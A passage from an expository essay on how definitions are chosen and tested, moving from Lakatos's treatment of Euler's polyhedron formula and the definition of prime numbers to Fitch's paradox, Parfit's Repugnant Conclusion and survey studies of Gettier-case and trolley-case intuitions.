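2. Draw a diagonal across each face that is not a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. Five diagonals give 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total stays the same either way.
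4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. So the total was 1 all along, and putting back the face from step 1 makes it 2.

Apart from the numbers, nothing here seems to depend on the solid being a cube. But a pupil objects to step 3, because removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edges. The teacher answers that one must start from the outside, and later adds that one must also choose the right order. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample, meaning one that refutes a step of the proof but not the formula, which still holds for the cube.

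The formula itself fails for other solids. A cube with a cubical hollow inside it has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier thought of this case after seeing crystals enclosed in transparent crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

A picture frame made of four pieces of wood with diagonal joints at the corners is another exception. Each piece shows four faces (front, back, outer side and inner side), so the frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. If we ignore the joints, the front and back each become a single ring-shaped face. The total is then 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and the frame seems to obey the formula. The count therefore depends on what one means by a face.

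### What to do about the picture frame

One response, which Lakatos calls *monster-barring*, is to deny that the exceptions are polyhedra. A pupil called Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Another pupil joins two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) along an edge, which makes one surface with a total of 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta replies that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. To exclude the picture frame, he adds a condition about cross-sections, which the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières actually proposed in 1890.

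An exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. The formula would then have no counterexamples, just as no Gettier case can refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief that is not a Gettier case. The definition also gives absurd results. It rejects a cube with a cubical hollow but accepts a cube with a hollow shaped like a picture frame, because the cube's outer surface contributes 2 to the total and the hollow's surface contributes 0.

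A more honest response is to restrict the claim to *convex* polyhedra, meaning those in which a straight line between any two points of the solid stays inside it. The formula holds for all of them, and Paulson (2023), in *Euler's Polyhedron Formula*, gives a computer-checked proof that also covers the corresponding shapes in higher dimensions. But the restriction leaves out many solids that obey the formula. An L-shaped block, for example, is not convex, and it gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

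The third response, which Lakatos prefers, is to find the step of the proof that fails. For both solids, it is step 1. The frame still cannot be flattened after one face is removed, just as an inner tube cannot be flattened after a patch is cut out. Removing an outer face from the hollow cube leaves the inner surface closed, so the cube cannot be flattened either.

Step 2 can also fail. If a small cube sits in the middle of a larger cube's top face, that face becomes a ring, and a line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge does not divide it in two. The total for this solid is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

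So we can call a polyhedron *simple* if none of its faces has a hole and its surface can be flattened once a face is removed. The formula holds for all simple polyhedra, including the L-shaped block. The philosopher Gregory Currie describes the general method as building the premises of the proof into the statement of the theorem. Lakatos calls a definition reached this way *proof-generated*.

This definition proved useful beyond saving a proof. If a polyhedron's surface is all in one piece and no face has a hole, the polyhedron obeys the formula exactly when it can be deformed into a sphere (*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, 2009). Bağçe and Başkent explain in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (2009) that the frame deforms into a *torus*, the surface of a ring. Topologists, who study what stays the same when a shape is stretched, later found that the total for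 a surface with *g* holes through it is 2 − 2*g*. The exceptions that Delta tried to exclude are examples of this more general law, since a frame with one opening gives 0 and a frame with two gives −2.

Epistemologists responded to Gettier in similar ways, but they had less to guide them. One step in Cauchy's proof failed for the frame, and mathematicians could use that step to identify the missing condition. Nobody had offered a proof that justified true belief is knowledge, so epistemologists could see from Gettier's cases that something was missing, but they had no faulty step to help them identify it.

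### Other reasons for choosing a definition

Lakatos may have exaggerated how many definitions come from proofs. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, studied ten standard definitions from ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behaviour of *dynamical systems* (mathematical models of things that change over time). All ten describe ways a system can be random. Only one came from a proof, and mathematicians had other good reasons for the rest.

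Mathematicians sometimes choose a definition because it captures an informal idea that helps describe the natural world. Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, for example, measures the highest average amount of information a system can produce per step. It is 1 bit for an endless series of fair coin tosses and about 2.58 bits for an endless series of fair die throws.

The definition of entropy is also proof-generated, meaning that it came out of a proof. In the 1950s mathematicians suspected that two systems could match in every respect that one standard method compared and still not be equivalent. The coin and the die match in those respects, but in 1958 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov showed that they are not equivalent, because equivalent systems must have the same entropy and theirs differ.

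Mathematicians may also want a definition that exactly matches a condition they already care about. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf was studying *ergodic* systems, whose possible states do not divide into two sizeable groups that never mix. He asked what property a system must have for two copies of it, running side by side, to together form an ergodic system. The answer is *weak mixing*.

An ergodic system need not be weakly mixing. For example, a clock hand that jumps forward by the same amount every second is ergodic if the amount is chosen so that the hand never returns exactly to an earlier position. In the long run it visits every part of the dial. But if two such hands start a quarter-turn apart, they stay a quarter-turn apart forever. The pair is therefore not ergodic, so the single hand is not weakly mixing.

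Werndl's last reason is that someone finds an unnecessary condition in an accepted definition. A rectangle is defined as a four-sided figure with four right angles, but three are enough, because the fourth must then be a right angle too. Kant's complaint about "curved" in the definition of a circle is an early example.

Werndl says she would be surprised to find a branch of mathematics in which only one of these reasons mattered. That claim rests on her general knowledge of mathematics, since her case study covers only one field. But the case study is enough to show that mathematicians can keep several exact definitions of a vague idea. They do not have to decide which of the ten definitions captures what "random" really means, because they use them for different things.

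De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, add that mathematicians like definitions that give them a mental image or that pick out the properties responsible for many results. These preferences depend partly on what people find easy to think with, so two definitions that cover exactly the same things can still differ in value.

### Why 1 is not a prime number

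Mathematicians chose to define "prime" so that 1 is excluded, whereas someone could discover that 8,633 is not prime. Caldwell and Xiong (2012), in *What is the smallest prime?*, call the status of 1 "a matter of choice, context and tradition". Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, so for him 1 was not a number and the question of whether it was prime did not arise. Once mathematicians accepted 1 as a number, they disagreed about whether it was prime. Euler excluded it from the primes and Christian Goldbach included it. The French number theorist V. A. Lebesgue excluded it in 1856, included it in 1859 and excluded it again in 1864. As late as 1933, G. H. Hardy's well-known textbook began its list of primes with 1.

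*Prime numbers* gives the usual reason for not counting 1 as prime, which is that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. If 1 were prime, 12 could be written as 2 × 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, and so on. This reason is weaker than it looks, because, as Caldwell and Xiong point out, earlier mathematicians who counted 1 as prime simply reworded the theorem to say "primes greater than 1".

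In 1914, the American mathematician D. N. Lehmer argued for counting 1 as a prime. He accepted that excluding it made some theorems slightly simpler, but said that the same reasoning would exclude 2, which is also an exception to many theorems. He added that if 1 is neither prime nor composite, it needs a class to itself.

The best answer to Lehmer comes from wider number systems. The *Gaussian integers* are the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers (positive, negative or zero) and *i* is the square root of −1. In this system 5 can be written as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) or as (1 + 2*i*)(1 − 2*i*). These factorisations differ only by factors of *i* and −*i*, because 1 + 2*i* is *i* times 2 − *i*, and 1 − 2*i* is −*i* times 2 + *i*. The numbers 1, −1, *i* and −*i* divide everything in the system, and mathematicians call them *units*. Factorisation is unique only if we ignore units,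 so we have to keep them apart from the primes. Lehmer's class has a single member because 1 is the only unit among the positive whole numbers.

Mathematicians could have chosen either definition of "prime" without inconsistency. They had a reason to prefer one, but it had little to do with what people already meant by the word.

### Capturing enough of an older idea

In an online discussion of whether philosophers could repeat the success of mathematical definitions, one participant gave the example of "infinite". Mathematicians commonly call a collection infinite if and only if one can pair its members, one to one, with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are infinite by this definition, because pairing each number *n* with 2*n* (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6) matches all of them with only the even ones. A collection of three coins is not infinite, because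 we cannot pair three coins one to one with two or fewer of them.

The participant accepted that this definition does not exactly match the earlier meaning of "infinite". For example, it conflicts with the old principle that a whole is greater than its part. But it captures enough of the older idea to deserve the same name, and it is much clearer. Another participant objected that people also use "infinite" for things the definition doesn't cover, such as a process that never ends. A third replied that a definition of an infinite *collection* need not cover every use of the word, just as "unmarried man" defines "bachelor" although it does not fit "Bachelor of Arts".

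This exchange suggests that philosophers could aim more modestly for a definition of "knowledge" that captures enough of the everyday concept, and stop worrying about the remaining mismatches. But someone has to judge how much is enough. For "infinite", mathematicians could point to what the definition let them prove, such as that a line has more points than there are whole numbers.

### What plays the part of theorems?

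Kant's contrast is therefore too sharp. Mathematicians sometimes start from a given concept, find counterexamples and have to decide how to handle them. But they can judge a decision by the theorems it makes possible, as well as by how well it fits the word. Hilbert's undefined points and lines are also justified by the theorems they make possible.

This also makes some disputes about words harmless. Suppose one mathematician says a picture frame is a polyhedron and another denies it. The first says Euler's formula holds for simple polyhedra, and the second says it holds for all polyhedra. They agree on the facts about every solid, and each can translate the other's theorem without loss. To treat "knowledge" or "good" like this, we need a standard other than usage for choosing between definitions, which is what Carnap called fruitfulness.

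Explanations are one candidate. Timothy Williamson describes a burglar who spends all night searching a house for a diamond, at great risk of being caught. We can explain this by saying he knew the diamond was there. Suppose instead that someone he had every reason to trust had told him it was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. He would still have had a justified true belief that there was a diamond in the house, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed. So "he knew" explains the long search better than "he had a justified true belief".

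This is evidence that Gettier's distinction matters, because it concerns what the burglar does, not whether we would say he "knows". But it does not fix an exact boundary, since a stubborn burglar might keep searching on a guess and a cautious one might give up even though he knew. We could also explain the difference more directly by saying that the second burglar relied on a false belief that he was about to test.

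Explanations that need the word "good" are harder to find. In 1977 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman asked readers to imagine coming round a corner and seeing children set fire to a cat. You see at once that this is wrong. To explain why you think so, Harman argued, we need to mention your upbringing and moral sensibility, but not the wrongness of the act. His opponents answer that some explanations need moral facts, as when a historian says that a people revolted because their government was unjust. A sceptic can replace "unjust" with a description of the taxes, the beatings and the people's anger. If the replacement explains the revolt equally well, the explanation gives us no reason to prefer one definition of "unjust" to another.

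A second possible test of a definition is its effect on what people do. Suppose a hospital forbids nurses to give penicillin unless they know that the patient is not allergic to it. The managers could define "know" as having read the patient's notes, or as having read the notes and asked the patient. They could then weigh the number of allergic reactions under each definition against the time each check takes. This is almost as objective as a mathematical test, but it selects a definition for only one of the many purposes for which people use "know". The same definition would be absurd for someone telling a visitor which floor the ward is on.

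For "good", this test has the same problem as Carnap's fruitfulness, since people who disagree about what is good will disagree about which effects count in a definition's favour. They can agree to reject a definition that would lead to mass starvation, but the definitions that philosophers seriously defend rarely have effects that everyone would condemn, so the test mostly excludes definitions that nobody holds.

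The closest counterpart to a theorem about polyhedra is a theorem about knowledge. In 1963, the year of Gettier's article, the American logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if there is any truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody *could* know:

1. Suppose that *p* is true and that nobody ever knows it. For example, *p* might state how many leaves a certain oak had on 1 June 1700.
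2. Then the longer statement "*p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*" is true as well.
3. Suppose that someone knew this longer statement. They would then know its first half, *p*.
4. Whatever people know is true, so the second half would also be true, and nobody would ever know that *p*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody could know the longer statement.

The only properties of knowledge the proof uses are that people know only truths and that anyone who knows "*p* and *q*" knows *p* and knows *q*. Philosophers can therefore prove surprising things about knowledge without first defining it or settling what to say about Gettier cases.

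For the same reason, the proof does not help us choose between definitions that have both properties. It does separate them from Nozick's definition. On his definition, an accurate thermometer can let you know that it is 21 degrees, but not that the thermometer isn't wrongly showing 21 in a room at 18. Suppose you believe a single statement that joins these claims with "and". If the statement were false, that would most likely be because the temperature was different, in which case the thermometer would have shown something else and you would not have believed the statement. So by Nozick's conditions you can know the whole statement without knowing its second half, which makes step 3 invalid on his definition, and Fitch's proof fails.

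Most epistemologists count this against Nozick, since it seems obvious that someone who knows two things together knows each of them. But a philosopher convinced that people could, in principle, know every truth might count it in his favour. The theorem shows what each definition requires us to give up, and people still have to decide which loss is worse.

Formal results about "better" lead to the same difficulty. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared populations of different sizes, and simple numbers show how his argument works. Let 10 stand for an excellent life and anything above 0 for a life worth living:

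1. Population A has 100 people at level 10. Add 100 more people at level 4, whose existence harms nobody. The result seems at least as good as A.
2. Now compare this with population B, which has 200 people at level 8. B has a higher total (1,600 instead of 1,400), a higher average and no inequality. So B seems better than the enlarged population.
3. If B is better than something at least as good as A, then B is better than A.
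4. By repeating these steps, we can reach an enormous population whose members' lives are barely worth living, and it too is better than A.

Parfit called the last result the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who proposes a definition of "better" must accept it or reject one of the steps that lead to it, just as the class in Lakatos's dialogue had to give up either Euler's formula or a step in Cauchy's proof. But the class could find the faulty step by trying to flatten the picture frame, which nobody could do. Philosophers have no such experiment for Parfit's argument. Some reject step 1, some reject step 3 and others accept the conclusion, and they defend their choices largely by saying which imagined populations seem better to them.

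## Whether judgements about cases are good evidence against a definition

A *case judgement* is a verdict on whether a word applies in a described case, such as when a philosopher says which of Parfit's populations seems better. A counterexample refutes a definition only if the verdict on the case is right, and in mathematics one can usually prove that it is. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but when *n* is 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This disproves the claim that the formula always gives a prime, without relying on anyone's intuition.

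Gettier had no such proof that Smith doesn't know about the ten coins, because it would have required an agreed definition of knowledge, and the definition was in dispute. He relied on his readers to agree with him, and nearly all the philosophers among them did. In 2001, three American philosophers reported how other people responded to similar stories.

### Bob, Jill and the stolen Buick

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob therefore thinks that she drives an American car. He is unaware that somebody has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

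Psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to group things by overall similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge and differs only in what makes it true, so Weinberg and colleagues expected East Asian students to say more often than Western students that he knows. Of 23 East Asian students, 13 (57%) said that Bob really knows, compared with 17 of 66 Western students (26%). Among 23 students with origins in the Indian subcontinent, 14 (61%) said so.

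In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, but he has no idea that this has happened. Of the Western students, 32% said that Charles knew the temperature, compared with 12% of the East Asian students. When scientists sent by the elders of his community did the rewiring, the figures were 35% and 25%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

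The philosophers concluded that any method of building a theory of knowledge from judgements about cases will produce different theories from different judgements, so those who rely on "our" judgements must explain why theirs count for more than other people's. They did not claim to have shown that the method fails. Hardly anyone in any group counted a gambler's lucky hunch as knowledge, and the philosophers allowed that people might come to agree after long discussion. But they suspected that the verdict people agreed on would depend on which examples those people had met first.

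The samples were too small to support a strong conclusion. If two of the 23 East Asian students had answered the other way, a majority of that group would have sided with Gettier. Another weakness is that all the students read the stories in English. Hawke and Schoonen (2020) report in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* that several later teams failed to replicate the cultural differences.

### The same verdict in other languages

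Stich, one of the three philosophers, later helped produce the best evidence against their result. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home. He phones a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones is there after a car crash. That patient is a different woman, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital, so he is right that his wife is in hospital. In another story, a man sees a colleague's faked photographs of a holiday in Las Vegas, while a different colleague has secretly been there.

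The team collected answers from 521 people but analysed only 245 of them, mainly because they excluded people who thought a character's belief was unjustified. They asked about knowledge in two ways, either asking whether the character knows or offering a choice between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows but he doesn't actually know".

On the second question, between 65% and 95% of participants said the characters did not know, depending on the country and the story, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. On the plain question, nearly two-thirds of the Bengali speakers in India said the characters knew. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because the usual Bengali verb, *jáná*, can also mean something closer to "believe".

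The wording of the second question may have swayed undecided participants towards the philosophers' diagnosis. But it did not make participants deny knowledge in every case, since the same people chose that answer far less often for a man looking at a red table in good light.

Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested the hospital story at 24 sites in 23 countries and analysed 2,230 answers in 17 languages (*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*). When asked whether Paul knew or only thought he knew, most people at 23 of the sites, usually 70% to 90%, denied that he knew. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too few to show much. When asked simply whether Paul knew, most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that he did. So people in very different societies draw Gettier's distinction when a question invites them to, but many also use "know" more loosely.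 Anyone who defines the word has to say which use the definition covers.

People who did better on a short reasoning test, in which the intuitive answers are wrong, were more likely to share Gettier's verdict. The odds of sharing it were two to three times as high for people with a perfect score as for those who scored zero. This gives some support to philosophers who say that only careful judgements count, though earlier studies found no effect of reflection. In the same survey, the verdict was also linked to personality, which is harder to justify. Conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

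Western and Eastern philosophers had also used such cases for centuries before anyone ran surveys, as Nagel (2012) points out in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*. The Indian philosopher Sriharsha was one of them.

### Some Gettier stories work and others don't

Agreement about Paul does not extend to every story that philosophers class with his. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, gave 135 Americans one of three versions of a story about Darrel, an ecologist who sees an animal with red markings and records it as a red speckled ground squirrel. In the ordinary version, 81% said that he knows there is such a squirrel in the area. In the second version, prairie dogs with the same markings have invaded the park, but the animal he sees happens to be a squirrel, and 67% said that he knows. In the third, the animal is one of the prairie dogs, and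 only 16% said that he knows.

The version with prairie dogs nearby has the same structure as Goldman's fake barns case, where most epistemologists are said to deny knowledge, but most of these participants said the person had it. The gap between 81% and 67% was not statistically significant, but only about 45 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

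Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 4,724 people in 19 regions. Each person judged several cases, drawn from three stories. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases. This is good evidence that people across many cultures see a difference, but their judgements are far from the near-unanimity that textbooks lead readers to expect. If four in five people attributed knowledge in the ordinary cases, a ratio of 1.86 would mean that at least two in five still did in the Gettier cases. The gap also varied by story and was smallest for Darrel's squirrel.

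The spread between stories is wider still in a British study. De Bruin (2021), in *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education*, analysed answers from 1,664 people in the UK, each of whom read one story. Two of the stories were those about Jill's car and Las Vegas. In a third, Peter leaves his watch on a table, and while he showers, a burglar swaps it for a different watch. Peter still believes, correctly, that there is a watch on the table.

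| Story | Usual verdict among philosophers | Participants who said "knows" |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary true belief about a book | Knows | 87% |
| Peter's watch | Doesn't know | 74% |
| A false belief about a banknote | Doesn't know | 28% |
| Jill's car | Doesn't know | 17% |
| Las Vegas | Doesn't know | 8% |

More than a quarter of participants said that someone knew something false, so some of the "knows" answers in any such survey probably come from loose usage or careless reading. But carelessness can't explain why the answers about the watch and the car differed so much.

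One explanation is that Peter saw a real watch, while the man in the Las Vegas story saw only fakes. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey tested this idea in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities* and found some support for it, though not all of their results held in both the United States and India. But the idea doesn't explain the difference between the watch and the car. Bob's evidence was genuine too, because Jill really drove a Buick, and in both stories another object of the same general kind replaces the original. Perhaps people are more generous to Peter because he saw his watch only minutes ago. Whatever the reason, people don't judge all Gettier cases alike, so a definition that matches their judgement about the car may contradict their judgement about the watch.

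De Bruin also looked for an effect of social class. Weinberg and colleagues had found one among passers-by in New Jersey, but had classified people only by whether they had been to college. De Bruin used a measure based on income, savings, acquaintances and leisure activities, and found no reliable difference between classes. The evidence for an effect of education was mixed.

### Order and wording in moral cases

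Moral philosophers test definitions of "right" on cases such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge, which will kill him. If the right act is the one with the best results, both acts seem equally right. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man, so the two cases together look like a counterexample to that definition.

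These verdicts depend partly on how the cases are presented. In 1996 the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported that people agreed more readily with an act when its description mentioned those it would save than when it mentioned those it would kill. People also tend to think worse of diverting the trolley when they have just considered pushing the man.

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy makes people's judgements about moral cases less dependent on the order in which they see them. They gave cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and the order affected all three groups about equally. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is worse than inconsistent verdicts on single cases, because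 cases are supposed to be an independent check on principles.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the effect by making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't help, and neither did expertise in the specific problem. Philosophers were also as likely as other academics to change their choice between two medical programmes when the outcome for the same 600 people was described as "400 people will die" instead of "200 people will be saved". Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) later tested expert ethicists for five known biases and found that they had a small advantage in some cases but were not immune.

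None of this makes moral judgement random. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that most people in experiments on wording would have given the same verdict whichever wording they saw. But a philosopher who relies on a verdict about the footbridge case can't easily tell whether a different order would have reversed it.

Judgements about knowledge can shift too. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found that people were less willing to say that a man like Charles knows the temperature after reading a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after reading a clear case of ignorance. Hawke and Schoonen report only small to moderate effects of order and wording in Gettier cases.

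### Giving up the method

Edouard Machery, who led the surveys of the hospital story, nevertheless concluded in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that philosophers should stop relying on such cases and suspend judgement about the standard ones, including Gettier's. He argues that irrelevant influences on judgement are widespread, and that philosophers' cases tend to make judgements unreliable, for example by describing unusual situations and separating things that normally go together.

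If Machery is right, Gettier's cases no longer refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief (JTB). But almost every other rejected definition becomes viable again too, including Goldman's causal condition, Nozick's tracking conditions and Sartwell's claim that knowledge is simply true belief. We also couldn't rely on Malcolm's judgement that the friend with no reason to expect water didn't know it would be there. Without such judgements, we would have to choose between definitions by tests such as Weatherson's simplicity or Carnap's fruitfulness. In ethics, utilitarians would no longer have to explain away the judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

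Machery thinks that philosophers should give up ambitious claims about what holds in every possible case. A definition with no possible counterexamples makes such a claim, so he does not use his argument to defend the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. His view would revive the old definitions only as descriptions of ordinary cases.

Machery's argument cannot apply to everyday judgements about who knows what, because he accepts that we are generally good at making them. He therefore needs Gettier's cases to be different in kind from everyday ones, and it is not obvious that they are.

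### Trusting verdicts about ordinary situations

Hawke and Schoonen reply that a mix-up between two patients with the same name is an ordinary event, so if people judge knowledge well in everyday life, there is no special reason to distrust their judgement about Paul. In one survey, 85% of respondents denied that Paul knew, but only 63% denied that someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock knows the time. Machery treats such gaps as a sign that these judgements are unreliable. Hawke and Schoonen answer that the two stories differ in more than wording, so people may have good reason to respond differently.

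Timothy Williamson also defends the method, which he thinks needs no special faculty of intuition. On his account, the reasoning runs:

1. The situation in the hospital story could happen.
2. If it did, someone would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. So it is possible to have a justified true belief without knowledge.

Step 2 is the kind of judgement people make whenever they think about what would happen if things were different. It can go wrong, especially if the situation is far-fetched, and also because a story leaves things out. Suppose a neighbour had also told Paul which hospital his wife was in. Then he would know, and everything in the story would still be true. Ernest Sosa used a similar point against the 2001 study, suggesting that people from different cultures may fill in a story differently and so judge different cases. For instance, a reader might assume that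 Jill always buys American cars, in which case Bob's reason would have more to do with the truth of his belief.

Weinberg and Alexander take a more cautious view than Machery. They hold that some judgements about cases are trustworthy, but that we need experiments to find out which.

On any of these views, JTB stays refuted, because Gettier's own cases probably have the same structure as the hospital story. Definitions that fail only in strange or disputed cases become more plausible. Those of Turri and Sosa, on which a person knows when their ability explains why they are right, gain the most, since their main difficulty was Henry and the fake barns. Turri has an interest in finding that people think Henry knows, but a 2016 study by Horvath and Wiegmann also found that even specialists in the theory of knowledge tended to attribute knowledge in cases like Henry's. Goldman's causal condition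 would also lose its best-known counterexample, though the museum visitor who sees a mirror image of a spring would remain a problem for it.

The same policy rules out some counterexamples in ethics but not others. Moore's beautiful world that nobody ever sees is too remote to refute a definition on which only experiences can be good. Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl is in an ordinary situation, so her case remains a problem for the definition of "wrong" as "harmful to someone".

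If a definition only has to describe how people use a word, agreement among nearly all competent speakers that the word doesn't apply to a case is about the best evidence there can be. But Williamson and Machery both think that philosophers use cases to learn about knowledge itself, not about the word. Everyone could agree about a case and still be wrong about what knowledge is, and Hawke and Schoonen rely on the further assumption that ordinary judgements about knowledge are usually accurate.

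### Do philosophers rely on reactions at all?

According to *Philosophical producers, philosophical consumers, and the metaphilosophical value of original texts* (Landes 2022), Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen argue that philosophers who present famous cases hardly mention intuitions and support their verdicts with arguments. If they are right, all these experiments wrongly assume that the philosophers relied on the kind of reactions that surveys collect.

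Gettier's article fits this reading fairly well. He writes that it is "equally clear" that Smith does not know, which sounds like an appeal to the reader's reaction, but he immediately gives a reason involving Smith's own uncounted coins. Cappelen makes the same reply to the experiment on the man who senses temperatures. The case comes from the American philosopher Keith Lehrer, who argued that the man has no idea that his thoughts about the temperature are correct. Cappelen thinks it is no objection to Lehrer that people's reactions vary with the order of the cases, because Lehrer's case doesn't rest on them.

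Landes answers that what an author relied on matters less than what convinced the readers. Many philosophers know a famous case only from lectures or conversation, and those who read the article usually judge the case for themselves rather than take the author's word. If their own reactions persuaded them that JTB was false, it matters whether those reactions are reliable, whatever Gettier himself relied on. The philosopher Jessica Brown objects that Deutsch and Cappelen's view also fails to explain the history of epistemology after Gettier.

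Their view would revive only some of the rejected definitions. JTB would stay refuted whatever the surveys found, provided that Gettier's reason is a good one. The fake-barn case would also keep some force, because Goldman gave a reason too, which is that Henry can't tell a barn from the fakes around it. The view would help definitions whose critics offer little more than a verdict. For example, the simplest reliabilist definition could survive Turri's story of the disguised dog that follows Shep around, since Turri offers little more than his own verdict on it.

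But the reasons need support too. Gettier's reason for denying that Smith knows is good only if knowledge requires a connection between a person's grounds and what makes the belief true. Someone who thinks knowledge is just true belief will deny this, and the most natural way to persuade them is to describe a person who guesses correctly and ask whether that person knew.
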